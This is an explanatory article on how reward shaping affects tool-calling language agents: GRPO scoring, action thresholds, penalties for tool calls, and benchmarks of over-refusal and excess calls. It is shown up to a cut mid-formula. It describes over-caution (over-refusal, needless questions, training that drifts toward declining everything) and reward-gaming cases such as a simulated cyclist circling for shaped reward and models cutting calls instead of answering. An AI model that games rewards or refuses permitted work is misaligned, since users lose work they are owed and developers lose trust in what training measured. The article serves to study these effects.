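# Reward shaping for tool-calling language agents and its side effects on refusal and caution

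## How rewards train an agent to call tools

Reward shaping for tool-calling language agents is the practice of adding terms to a training reward so that a language model uses outside software more accurately, less often or with more care. A tool-calling agent is a language model that can search the web, run code, edit files or send a payment by writing a request in a fixed format, which a program then carries out. Developers train such agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring rule (the reward) grades each attempt, and the training procedure makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. An agent can do damage by acting and can fail by holding back, so the choice of what to reward and penalise also affects how readily it refuses, asks questions or gives up.

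### One request, step by step

Suppose a user types "cancel my 3 pm meeting" to an assistant with access to a calendar. The developer's software has already listed the available tools in the prompt, each with a name, a plain description and its parameters. One tool, `list_events`, takes a date and returns that day's appointments. Another, `delete_event`, takes an event's identifier and a yes-or-no setting for notifying the other attendees. The model can access the calendar only through these tools, and its prompt doesn't yet show what is scheduled for 3 pm.

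The model first writes, as part of its reasoning, that it needs the event's identifier before it can delete anything. It then writes a tool call, a short structured text such as `{"name": "list_events", "parameters": {"date": "today"}}`. The call does nothing until a program runs it. In the training environment described in *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (Sha, Tian and colleagues, 2025), the model pauses after writing the call while the environment decodes it, checks that the requested function exists, runs it and returns the result. In this example, the result would show one entry at 3 pm, a budget review. The model reasons again, calls `delete_event` with the right identifier, receives confirmation that the deletion succeeded and tells the user that the budget review has been cancelled.

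The full record of such an attempt is called a trajectory. In *ToolRL*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) write it as a series of triples (*r*₁, *T*₁, *o*₁), (*r*₂, *T*₂, *o*₂), …, where *r* is the reasoning at a step, *T* is the set of tool calls, and *o* is the response from the tools or the user. During training, they prompt the model to think at every step and then write a tool call, a reply to the user, or both. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) add an optional safety check before each action and let the model choose to refuse just as it can choose to call a tool, so their trajectories end in either an answer or a refusal. They also exclude the tools' output from the training update, so that the model learns how to use a calendar listing, for example, rather than how to predict one.

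### From scores to training

Developers can also train an agent to imitate recorded examples of good tool use (supervised fine-tuning). Reinforcement learning instead uses the model's own attempts and needs only a way to score them. Suppose the model makes four attempts at the meeting request. Two delete the budget review, one deletes the wrong appointment, and one ends by asking which meeting the user means, although the calendar shows only one at 3 pm. A reward for task success gives them 1, 1, 0 and 0.

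Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems, turns such scores into a training signal by comparing each attempt with the others at the same prompt. An older method, PPO, trains a second model, typically of similar size, to supply the baseline. GRPO uses the group's own average and so saves that cost. The advantage of attempt *i* is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *μ*) / *σ*

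where *r*ᵢ is its reward, *μ* the group's mean and *σ* the group's standard deviation. For the four attempts the mean is 0.5. Every score lies 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is 0.5 as well, and the advantages come out at +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training then raises the probability of the text in the two successful attempts and lowers it in the other two. The attempt that destroyed an appointment and the attempt that asked one question too many receive exactly the same push.

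The size of the advantages depends partly on how the standard deviation is computed, as *OR Else* (2026) notes. Qian and colleagues divide by the number of attempts, while dividing by one less would give ±0.87 here. The make-up of the group matters more. With one success in four, the success gets +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. With four equal scores, every advantage is zero, so a group that is all correct or all wrong contributes no signal, a limitation that *ToolVision* (2026) also points out. Dividing by *σ* also means that a penalty's stated size is not the size of its effect in training.

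Basic GRPO gives every token (a word or word fragment) in an attempt the same advantage. If one of the successful attempts checked the weather before cancelling the meeting, training reinforces the weather call along with the rest. *DeepSeekMath* describes a variant that scores each step separately, which requires a way to judge each step.

Two devices limit how far training moves the model. Clipping removes the gain from pushing a token's probability far from its value when the model generated the attempts. A KL penalty lowers the training objective as the model drifts from a reference copy, usually the model before this training. *DeepSeekMath* used the penalty, with 64 attempts per question. Qian and colleagues used four attempts and dropped the penalty so that the model could adapt more freely to their format, and they report faster convergence with comparable performance. The penalty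 also keeps a model close to its earlier habits of refusing and asking, so dropping it can affect caution as well as training speed.

### A plain reward for tool use

Success or failure on the whole task is a thin signal, because a call can be nearly right. The ToolRL reward therefore gives partial credit. It has a format part, worth 1 if the required fields appear in the right order and 0 otherwise, and a correctness part that runs from −3 to 3. For correctness, a program compares the model's calls with reference calls and counts matches in tool names, parameter names and parameter values. It then rescales the count:

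correctness = 6 × (points earned / points possible) − 3

Suppose the reference call is `delete_event` with the budget review's identifier and notification switched on. A call can earn four points for matching it: one each for the tool name, the parameter names and the two values. A perfect, well-formatted call earns 3 for correctness and 1 for format, for a total of 4. A call with notification switched off earns three of the four points, which makes 1.5 for correctness and 2.5 in total. A call that deletes the wrong event also earns 2.5. The penalty for a mistake depends on the number of mismatched fields, not on the damage the call would do.

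Extra calls lower the reward, but not always. If the model makes the perfect call and adds an unnecessary `send_email`, the overlap in tool names falls to one half and the total drops from 4 to 3.25. If it instead adds a second `delete_event` that removes some other appointment, the total stays at 4 under the published formula, taken literally, because the formula compares sets of tool names and the set has not changed.

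The design depends on having a reference answer for each step. Qian and colleagues took 4,000 examples from existing tool-use collections, split the longer ones into single steps and put the earlier dialogue into the prompt. Half came from a collection where some examples require a tool call and others only a reply. *MATCH* (2026) groups other designs into those that reward only a fully correct result, those that add a penalty for extra calls, and those that add a signal for misused tools. The penalty and the signal go beyond task success and are reward shaping in the strict sense.

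### Acting wrongly and failing to act

*Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, treats the decision whether to use a tool as part of correctness. An agent can make the wrong decision by calling a tool when it shouldn't or by not calling one when it should.

| Error | Definition | Example with the calendar |
|---|---|---|
| *Acting when it should not* | | |
| Unnecessary call | A call the task did not require | The agent searches the web for calendar instructions before deleting the event |
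| Spurious call | An unnecessary call that a surface feature of the prompt triggers | The user wants wording for a cancellation note, and the word "cancellation" sets off a calendar lookup |
| Unsafe call | A call that causes harm, breaks a rule or exceeds what the user authorised | The agent deletes the whole weekly series |
| *Not acting when it should* | | |
| Over-refusal | Refusing a legitimate, permitted request | The agent declines because other people attend the meeting |
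| Needless question | Asking for information or approval that the task does not call for | The agent asks which meeting, with only one at 3 pm |
| Avoided tool | Leaving a useful tool unused | The agent explains how to delete the event by hand |

All the entries in the lower half of the table are forms of over-caution. Whether a behaviour belongs in the table at all depends on the request. Sha and colleagues sort requests into benign ones, which the agent should carry out, malicious ones, which it should refuse, and sensitive ones, which are innocent but risky enough that it should ask for approval first. A response earns no reward if it stops to ask for approval on a benign request or fails to ask on a sensitive one.

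A model that tends to act too freely can also be too cautious. Agarwal and colleagues found that small models not trained with their method frequently followed instructions planted by attackers, misused tools or refused benign requests.

### Abstention is not refusal

An agent abstains when it declines to answer or to call a tool because it lacks the knowledge, the information or a suitable tool. It refuses when it judges the request harmful or forbidden. Qian and colleagues give two examples of abstention from one of their trained models, neither involving a harmful request. In the first, a user wanted a cinema ticket in San Jose for 11 p.m., and the model asked for the film and the date instead of inventing them. In the second, a user asked for the slope of a line perpendicular to *y* = 3*x* + 2. The available tool found critical points of functions, so the model answered −1/3 without calling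 the tool.

The two can have the same wording, such as "I can't do that", so a grader has to know which one the task calls for. *UniACE* (2026), an evaluation framework, gives full marks for a polite explanation of the tools' limits when no tool call is appropriate, but the same explanation would be a failure in reply to the 3 pm request.

### Two recurring tests

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) contains 110 explicitly malicious agent tasks (440 with variants) in 11 categories such as fraud and harassment. Each task has a benign counterpart. For example, one task has the agent order a forged passport, and its counterpart has the agent report a lost one to a consular office. The benchmark measures how much of a task the agent completes and, separately, how often it refuses.

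Counting refusals separately matters because the completion score on malicious tasks falls both when an agent refuses and when it tries but fails. Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote the benign tasks to measure ability, so they designed them to draw few refusals. A low refusal rate on those tasks therefore does not show how an agent treats legitimate requests that sound alarming.

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that gives a model a request and a set of function descriptions and scores whether it produces the correct calls, largely by checking their structure. For some requests, none of the functions fits, and the correct response is to make no call.

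Two of BFCL's sub-scores correspond to the two directions of error. *LoopTool* (2025) defines irrelevance as the share of unsuitable requests on which the model correctly makes no call, and relevance as the share of suitable requests on which it makes an appropriate call, regardless of parameter values. The overall BFCL score depends little on either. According to the documentation for EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit, version 4 gives 40% of the weight to web search and memory tasks, 30% to multi-turn tasks, 10% to the group that contains irrelevance, and none to relevance.

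ToolRL's results on version 3 show that a model's overall score can rise while its irrelevance score falls. The reward raised the overall score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 42.0% to 58.4%, while imitation training on the same examples lowered it to 36.5%. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, both methods ended at about 44%. The smallest Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters, rose from 19.4% to 46.2% overall, but it went from calling tools too seldom to calling them too often: its relevance score rose from 44% to 100%, and its irrelevance score fell from 82% to 56%. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model improved on both measures.

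Qian and colleagues then varied the reward and trained again. The table gives the irrelevance score under four versions, each with GRPO.

| Reward | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.4% | 84.9% | 62.2% |
| No partial credit for correctness | 12.2% | 77.8% | 61.9% |
| Format and correctness with equal maximum | 16.4% | 78.1% | 59.6% |
| Added payment for longer reasoning | 4.5% | 71.2% | 63.8% |

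None of these changes targeted the decision whether to call a tool. Yet each of them almost eliminated the smallest model's ability to avoid calling an unsuitable tool, while its relevance score stayed at 94% or above. The 3-billion Qwen model lost 7 to 14 points, and the Llama model barely changed. These comparisons are stronger evidence that the reward caused the shift than a before-and-after measurement would be, but they give only one figure per setting, with no spread across repeated runs. The relevance scores are even less precise, since they move in steps of five to six points, which is consistent with a test of only 17 or 18 prompts.

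## How payoffs decide whether an agent acts, asks or declines

In the calendar example, a success-or-failure reward gave a score of 0 to both the attempt that deleted the wrong appointment and the one that asked a needless question. Under such a reward, an agent loses nothing by trying, however poor its chances. An asymmetric reward penalises opposite errors differently, for example by deducting more for a harmful call than for a task left undone. Simple arithmetic is enough to work out how cautious a given set of rewards and penalties would make an ideal agent, meaning one that knows its chances and maximises its expected reward.

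### The action threshold

Let *p* be the probability that a call succeeds. Success earns *a*, a bad call earns −λ, and declining earns *r*₀. Acting has an expected reward of *pa* − (1 − *p*)λ. It beats declining when that amount exceeds *r*₀, which rearranges to

*p* > (λ + *r*₀) / (*a* + λ)

The right-hand side is the action threshold, the probability of success above which acting has a higher expected payoff than declining. It is the position of the payoff for declining on a scale from 0 at the worst payoff to 1 at the best. With *a* = 1, λ = 4 and *r*₀ = 0, the payoff for declining is four fifths of the way from −4 to 1, so the threshold is 0.8. Doubling all three payoffs, or adding the same amount to each, leaves the threshold unchanged.

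When *a* = 1 and *r*₀ = 0, the threshold is λ/(1 + λ). Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) call this Chow's threshold in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may reject an input instead of classifying it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* states the rule as abstaining when the expected loss from predicting exceeds the cost of abstaining.

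Suppose an agent receives ten legitimate requests, and its chances of success on them are 0.95, 0.92, 0.88, 0.84, 0.78, 0.72, 0.65, 0.55, 0.35 and 0.15. With *a* = 1 and *r*₀ = 0, the penalty alone determines which requests it attempts.

| λ | Action threshold | Requests attempted | Expected successes | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 6.79 | 3.21 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 8 | 6.29 | 1.71 |
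| 4 | 0.8 | 4 | 3.59 | 0.41 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 2 | 1.87 | 0.13 |

Raising the penalty λ from 0 to 1 prevents 1.5 expected failures and loses half an expected success. Going from 1 to 4 loses about two successes for each failure avoided, and going from 4 to 9 loses about six, because the agent is now giving up requests that it would usually have got right. At λ = 9, the agent maximizes its expected reward by completing fewer than two of the ten requests.

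Rewarding the agent for declining raises its threshold for acting, while penalizing it for declining lowers the threshold. At λ = 4, a reward of 0.5 for declining raises the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9, the same as increasing λ to 9. A penalty of 0.5 lowers it to 0.7, and the agent attempts six requests instead of four. If declining earns the same reward as success, the threshold reaches 1 and the agent never acts.

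Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, point out that a common scheme, +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining, sets the threshold at 0.5. They also describe a scheme in which the user states a risk score *t* and the reward for declining is 2*t* − 1, which makes the threshold exactly *t*. They derive their own reward for declining, 1 − 2*p*, with *p* estimated from the model's own attempts, so declining earns −1 on a question the model always gets right. This keeps the threshold at 0.5 but doubles the difference in reward between attempting and declining at every other value of *p*.

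Using a single λ also treats every bad call as equally harmful. A mistaken `list_events` wastes a moment, while a mistaken `delete_event` can lose an appointment, so an agent should require a much higher probability of being right before deleting than before listing. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a framework for choosing between inaction, dialogue and action, notes more generally that a fixed probability cut-off may not be optimal when actions differ in other respects.

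### The price of a question

An agent that can talk to its user can also send a confirmation request, which shows the user the planned call and waits for approval. Suppose the user's answer settles whether the call is right. With probability *p* the user says yes, and the agent makes the call and earns 1. Otherwise it drops the plan and earns 0. Asking reduces the reward by *c* in either case, so the expected reward for asking is *p* − *c*.

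Asking beats declining when *p* > *c*, and it beats acting at once when the expected penalty it avoids, λ(1 − *p*), exceeds *c*. Asking is therefore the best choice when *c* < *p* < 1 − *c*/λ.

With *c* = 0.1 and λ = 4, the agent asks whenever the chance of success is between 0.1 and 0.975, which covers all ten requests. It completes 6.79 requests on average and makes no bad calls. Its expected reward is 5.79, compared with 1.95 if it could only act or decline. On the request with a 0.95 chance of success, the call is already right 19 times in 20, so the user's approval is usually unnecessary.

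A reward that penalises bad calls heavily and questions lightly should therefore produce confirmation requests on almost everything, including calls the agent is nearly sure of. At *c* = 0.1, the agent acts without asking on two of the ten requests when λ = 1 and on none when λ = 4. Raising *c* to 0.5 while keeping λ = 4 makes it ask less: it acts on three requests, asks about five and declines two. Once *c* reaches λ/(1 + λ), here 0.8, it never asks. Whether the extra questions are needless depends on whether *c* reflects the burden of an interruption on the user. If that burden is 0.5 and the reward sets *c* at 0.1, five of the ten questions asked at λ = 4 are needless.

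An open question such as "which meeting do you mean?" can be worth more than a confirmation request, because the answer may let the agent correct a plan that would have failed. If the answer always does so, asking earns 1 − *c* and beats acting whenever *p* < 1 − *c*/(1 + λ), or 0.98 in this example. Asking also beats declining at every *p*, as long as *c* is below 1.

*Act or Clarify?* (2026), a study of when people ask for clarification, explains their choices by expected regret, which is how much the best available action loses on average compared with acting on full information. In the confirmation example, the expected regret is *p* for declining and λ(1 − *p*) for acting. The better option is the one with the smaller regret, and that regret is largest at the action threshold, so a question is most valuable there.

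An answer often resolves only part of the agent's uncertainty. Under the rule in *Value of Information* (2026), the agent averages the value of its best decision after each possible answer, then subtracts the value of acting now and a penalty for asking. It asks only if the result is positive. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) makes a similar comparison but bases the penalty on message length. There is no penalty up to a word budget, after which it rises to 1 at twice the budget.

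Developers need a value for *c*. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) describes a training reward that subtracts 0.03 per question, so a clinical decision worth 0.90 earns 0.81 after three questions. *RideWay* (2026), a benchmark for efficient task completion, instead estimates penalties from people's preferences between successful attempts at the same task. It uses separate penalties for extra user turns and extra tool calls, because a turn often makes the user wait or repeat something, while a call may usefully check that an option is still available.

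### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

The penalties and payments above are meant to change which behaviour earns the most. An older form of reward shaping provably does not. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, considered a function Φ, the potential, that assigns a number to every state an agent can be in. Moving from state *s* to state *s*′ earns an extra

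*F* = *γ*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

where *γ* is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. They proved that adding *F* leaves the optimal policy, the best rule for choosing actions, unchanged. They also proved that any other added reward of this kind can make the agent's best policy worse at the original task, unless something further is known about that task.

In the proof, each state's potential is added when the agent enters that state and subtracted when the agent leaves, so over a whole attempt only the start and end potentials remain. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, adds that in tasks that end, the potential at the end must not depend on the agent's last action, and that it is usually set to zero to ensure this. Every policy with the same starting state then gains or loses the same amount.

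In the calendar task, with *γ* = 1, a developer could set the potential to 0 at the start, 0.5 once the agent has the event's identifier and 0 at the end. The agent then gains 0.5 when it finds the identifier and loses 0.5 when the attempt ends, whether it deletes the event or declines. The early reward can speed up learning without favoring either choice. But if the developer set the final potential to 0.5 only for attempts in which the agent declines, the same formula would add 0.5 to the total reward for declining and, at λ = 4, raise the action threshold to 0.9.

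Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the 1999 paper, shows how adding rewards without a potential can go wrong. A bicycle loses 1 point per step and gains 100 at its goal. If a developer adds 3 points for each step towards the goal and subtracts nothing for steps away from it, a step forward and a step back together gain 1 point, and the bicycle scores more by going round in circles than by reaching the goal. Klassen quotes researchers whose simulated cyclist did this in 1998, riding circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. A potential subtracts 3 points for the step back, which removes the gain from circling.

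A penalty for bad calls is deliberately not of this form. In the earlier example, the best policy under plain task success attempts all ten requests, and the developer adds λ because that policy is too reckless. The theorem therefore does not rule out a loss of task completion, so the developer has to measure it.

Group-based training methods such as GRPO can also cancel a penalty, because they subtract the group's mean reward. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) describes a fixed deduction of 0.05 for each speaking turn. Every candidate in a group receives this deduction, so it cancels out and does not discourage speaking. The same reward also deducts 0.10 for an invalid request and 0.10 for leaving an answerable request pending. These penalties can affect what the model learns because they can differ between candidates.

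### Why agents call more tools than they need

A banking assistant asked to "check my balance" needs one call. It may also retrieve transactions, savings and card details, all of them private. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *OVERACT*, explain such extra calls by applying a threshold to each tool separately. Let θ be the agent's estimate of the probability that a tool belongs to the smallest set that would satisfy the request. Leaving out a needed tool (omission) costs *c*⁻, and calling an unneeded one (commission) costs *c*⁺. Calling the tool pays when

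θ > *c*⁺ / (*c*⁻ + *c*⁺)

This is the action threshold with *a* = *c*⁻, λ = *c*⁺ and *r*₀ = 0. If the penalty for omitting a needed call is four times the penalty for making an unneeded one, the threshold is 0.2, and the agent should call any tool with a better than one-in-five chance of being needed. Zhang and colleagues derive three predictions from a low threshold. Vague requests should lead to more extra calls, because more tools look relevant. Adding tools should increase the extra calls at a diminishing rate. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, should make little difference.

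The predictions were tested on 720 requests in eight domains, including banking, healthcare and smart homes, with six tools per domain. Two annotators read 240 original requests literally and marked the smallest set of tools sufficient for each. These requests were then paraphrased to bring the total to 720. The main measure is the number of tools called divided by the number needed. A second measure, the share of needed tools that the agent called, is used as a proxy for task completion, although it doesn't account for whether the arguments were correct or the calls worked.

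All seven models, from the Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi families, called more tools than they needed. The ratio of tools called to tools needed ranged from 1.18 for DeepSeek-v3 to 2.39 for DeepSeek-v4-Pro and averaged 1.72, or about 0.7 extra calls per request. DeepSeek-v3 also called only 80% of the needed tools, while the others called 90% to 98%, so its low ratio seems to come from calling fewer tools overall rather than choosing them better.

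Wording had the largest effect. The ratio was close to 1 for precise requests and about 2.7 for vague ones. Each request kept the same reference set in all its wordings, which makes the ratios directly comparable but the score for vague requests debatable. For "Give me an update on my finances", for example, the benchmark counts only the checking balance as needed. Human annotators judged 340 extra calls and considered 93% of those for precise requests unwanted, but only 64% of those for vague ones.

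The other two predictions also held. The ratio rose as the number of available tools grew from 4 to 24, then levelled off at about 2. The larger pools contained many tools from unrelated domains, but the ratio also levelled off in a further test of two models with only related tools, at about 4.2 with 15 to 20 tools. Temperature made no measurable difference.

These results fit the payoff explanation but don't establish it. A model that chose tools by their similarity to the request, with any fixed cut-off, would show the same patterns regardless of where the cut-off came from. Zhang and colleagues didn't vary the rewards, and they fitted their explanation to the data afterwards and call it interpretive.

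*One Policy Is Enough* (2026) varied the reward in an experiment with chemistry tools. One version gave credit for needed calls and did not penalize extra ones, which puts the threshold for making a call at zero. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on it made 18.33 calls per question when 3.15 were needed, and 97% of its attempts used up the call budget without producing an answer. Three rewards that also counted precision, the share of calls that were needed, kept the model within 0.1 calls of the right number. This is controlled evidence that the lack of a penalty for unneeded calls can cause excess calls, but it does not show that this caused them in the seven finished models.

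Zhang and colleagues also tried to reduce the extra calls by changing the prompt. The table gives averages over the seven models.

| Instruction to the agent | Tools called ÷ tools needed | Share of needed tools called |
|---|---|---|
| No added instruction | 1.72 | 93% |
| Use only the tools on an exact permission list | 0.96 | 95% |
| Do only what the user explicitly requested | 1.42 | 89% |
| Access the minimum data necessary | 1.18 | 86% |
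| Restate the request before acting | 1.74 | 96% |
| Ask one question if the request is ambiguous | 1.09 | 74% |

The permission list worked best, but someone has to know the right tools in advance, and the models tended to use any extra tools on the list. The completion figure for asking is low partly because of how the benchmark handled questions. When a user wrote "Help me with my trip stuff" and the agent asked which aspect of the trip, the benchmark supplied no reply and scored the attempt as zero.

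SelfAudit is a prompt that makes the agent list its planned calls, tie each one to words in the request and remove those it cannot justify. On moderately specific and vague requests, across four models, it cut the ratio from 2.28 to 1.68 and the private data exposed by extra calls by 43%. The share of needed tools called fell from 94% to 89%. Most of the drop in the ratio came from removal, which on its own brought it down to 1.74, while justification without removal raised it to 2.42. A one-sentence instruction to call only strictly required tools cut the ratio by 24%, nearly as much as the 26% from the full procedure. On DeepSeek-v3, however, SelfAudit increased the exposure of private data, along with the share of needed tools called.

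### When the agent misjudges its chances

The ideal calculation assumes that the agent knows *p*. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a paper on pattern recognition, shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors.

In the ten-request example with λ = 4, an agent that overrates its chances by 0.1 also attempts the requests at 0.78 and 0.72, which loses it half a point on average. An agent that underrates its chances by 0.1 skips the requests at 0.88 and 0.84, which would have earned it 0.6 points on average. It attempts the same two requests as an accurate agent with λ = 9, so an observer cannot work out the penalty from a trained model's caution alone.

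Training may also fail to reach the optimum that the payoffs define. Che and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a model trained with the +1, −λ, 0 rule drifts towards declining everything.

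## Penalties for unnecessary tool calls

Many developers train tool-using models on a reward that depends only on the final answer. An agent that answers from memory then scores the same as one that runs five searches first, provided both are right. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, write the choice as a comparison between the benefit of a call and its cost. Let *P*₁ be the chance of a correct answer with a tool call and *P*₀ the chance without one. If a correct answer earns *R* and a call costs *k*, the call pays when

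*P*₁ − *P*₀ > *k* / *R*

Without a penalty for tool calls, *k* is zero, and any improvement in the chance of success justifies a call. For example, a search that raises that chance from 0.9500 to 0.9501 is worth making.

GRPO's group comparison does not correct this. If all four attempts at a question are right but two make a needless call, their scores are equal, so they provide no training signal and the habit stays. A penalty of 0.05 per call changes the scores to 1, 1, 0.95 and 0.95. The advantages become +1, +1, −1 and −1, as large as those for right and wrong answers in the calendar example. Once a model answers a question reliably, even a tiny penalty can dominate what it learns from that question.

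Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter, rewarding only correct answers, and tracked how many calls the models made. On problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the 7-billion-parameter model went from 2.2 calls per problem to 6.8. The trained model's accuracy on the 2024 problems was 40%, compared with 10% for the original model, so some of the additional calls may have been useful.

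A bonus for tool calls makes *k* negative. If every attempt that uses a tool earns an extra 0.1, and a correct answer earns 1, the best policy uses the tool even when that lowers the chance of a correct answer by almost 10 percentage points. In a February 2026 study of a model that could crop and zoom into images, a bonus of 0.1 led to more calls on questions the model could already solve. ToolVision limits its bonus to questions where tools help.

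### A small charge on correct answers

To test whether the reward had caused the growth in calls, Zeng and colleagues trained their models further with a different reward. A wrong answer still earned −1. A correct answer earned 1 minus 0.05 for each call, up to 16 calls, so it never earned less than 0.2.

The penalty is mild. If a model has a 0.80 chance of answering correctly on its own, one call is worth making if it raises that chance above about 0.82, and five calls are worth making if they raise it above 0.91. The training method, a variant of GRPO called DAPO, also skips questions on which every attempt is right, so the penalty only affects questions on which some attempts fail. If one of four attempts at a question is correct without calls, one is correct with five calls and two are wrong, their advantages are +1.13, +0.86, −1.00 and −1.00. Training still reinforces the five-call attempt,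 though less than the attempt without calls.

The table gives accuracy, with calls per problem in brackets. GSM8K is a set of school-level word problems.

| Model and reward | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, correct answers only | 92.3% (2.2) | 40.0% (4.5) | 23.3% (8.6) | 5.1 |
| 7B, charge per call | 92.4% (0.3) | 35.8% (2.3) | 24.2% (2.5) | 1.7 |
| 32B, correct answers only | 94.1% (0.5) | 56.9% (3.2) | 54.7% (4.1) | 2.6 |
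| 32B, charge per call | 94.9% (0.1) | 59.2% (1.5) | 53.3% (1.7) | 1.1 |

Zeng and colleagues report that the penalty cut unnecessary calls by 66.7% for the 7B model and 60.7% for the 32B model, but both figures count all calls, including necessary ones. The 60.7% figure also uses a baseline average of 2.8 calls, whereas the results for the three tests average 2.6, which gives a cut of 58%. Mean accuracy fell by 1.1 points for the 7B model and rose by about 0.6 points for the 32B model.

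On GSM8K, tool calls almost disappeared and accuracy held, so nearly all of the calls had been unnecessary. But for the 7B model on AIME 2024, calls halved and accuracy dropped by 4.2 points (10 fewer correct answers in 240 attempts), so the model may have stopped making some calls that it needed.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. The penalized models had more training than the models in the rows above them, with 32 attempts per question instead of the standard 16. An appendix that tests group size with the same reward reports 4.7 calls and 57.5% mean accuracy at 32 attempts and a sampling temperature of 1.2. That is only slightly below the 5.1 calls of the 7B model trained without the penalty, and the paper does not explain the difference.

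A penalty on every call also doesn't teach a model which calls to keep. Zeng and colleagues estimated what each model could solve without tools by sampling 1,024 answers per question. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on questions it got right more than 90% of the time without tools, yet often made none on questions it got right less than 20% of the time. To address this, they used preference training, which compares pairs of attempts at the same prompt and favours the one with fewer calls. This cut calls by 83% in one 32-billion-parameter model and raised mean accuracy by 3 points.

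### Calls triggered by an irrelevant cue

A model rewarded for correct answers can also learn to call a tool for the wrong reason. *Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 1,000 questions. Half were factual questions from Natural Questions, where web search helps, and half were DeepMath problems, where a Python interpreter helps. Each training run attached one cue to all the factual questions and none of the math problems. The cue was a label resembling a web-index entry, a "reference" tag, or an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags. None of these cues carries any information about whether a question needs a search.

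The trained model then received mathematics problems in two versions, with and without the cue. Any difference in how often it searched is due to the cue, because the problem is the same. The table gives the search rate with the cue, then without it. The last two columns are for models trained with an added penalty for unnecessary calls.

| Cue in training | DeepMath | GSM8K | DeepMath, with charge | GSM8K, with charge |
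|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | 22.6% / 2.7% | 40.1% / 0.9% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.2% / 0.2% |
| Reference tag | 9.5% / 1.8% | 21.3% / 1.2% | 0.2% / 0.0% | 0.1% / 0.0% |
| Answer-tag instruction | 23.4% / 1.7% | 9.5% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.3% / 0.0% |

The web-index label had the largest effect, 39.2 points on GSM8K. When Yang and colleagues trained on the same questions without a cue, adding one at test time raised the search rate by at most 1.8 points. This indicates that pairing the cue with search during training caused the spurious calls, although each setting had only one training run.

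Testing only final answers would have missed most of the extra searching. The web-index label raised the search rate on GSM8K by 39 points but lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points, because the model could usually ignore what it found. The answer-tag instruction lowered accuracy more, from 93.4% without the cue to 81.6% with it.

The cue raised searches only when it was strongly paired with factual questions in training. With the answer-tag instruction, Yang and colleagues varied the share of cued training questions that were factual. At 80%, the cue still raised searches on DeepMath by 11.7 points, but at 70% it had no effect.

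Cues that resembled code, such as the header of a Python notebook cell, did not have a matching effect. When Yang and colleagues attached them to the mathematics problems, the model made few extra Python calls on factual questions. They attribute the difference to the model's competence with each tool. During training, accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%, so the model had learned to use search well but made little progress with Python. If so, a model becomes more open to such shortcuts as it gets better with a tool. But the two halves of the experiment also differed in subject and tool, and Yang and colleagues never varied competence on its own. The wording of the cue also mattered, because code-like cues on factual questions raised searches on mathematics by no more than 3.5 points.

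For the charge, a second model, GPT-5 Nano, read the question and each tool call and decided whether the call was necessary. The reward became

reward = task success − 0.5 × (number of calls judged unnecessary)

This penalty is ten times the one in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, and it also applies to wrong answers. A correct answer with three unnecessary calls scores −0.5, lower than a wrong answer with no calls, which scores 0. With this penalty, the model searched on at most 0.3% of mathematics problems, and its accuracy was about equal to or above that of the model trained without cues.

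Yang and colleagues report results for the model trained with the penalty only on mathematics, so it is unknown whether the penalty also reduced searches on factual questions, where they are needed. A model that had stopped searching altogether would also make zero searches on mathematics. The omission matters because training without the penalty or a cue had raised accuracy on Natural Questions from about 25% to 55%, a gain they credit to learning to search.

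The judge's instructions raise some concern because they define a call as necessary only if "a competent model" could not answer correctly without the tool. A small model may need to look up a fact that a competent one would remember, so the penalty could fall on a useful search. The instructions also count double-checking as unnecessary.

### Scaling the reward for a correct answer

If the reward subtracts a penalty for tool calls, a model can score higher by giving up on the answer. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025) found in *Acting Less is Reasoning More!* that when they added a reward for fewer calls to the reward for correctness, the model scored higher by making fewer calls without answering correctly. Their method, Optimal Tool Call-controlled Policy Optimization (OTC), multiplies the two rewards instead, so a wrong answer gets 0 however few calls the model made. Other designs optimise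 accuracy and the number of calls separately.

The multiplier depends on the training method. With PPO, an attempt that makes *m* calls has its reward multiplied by

cos(*mπ* / (2*m* + *c*))

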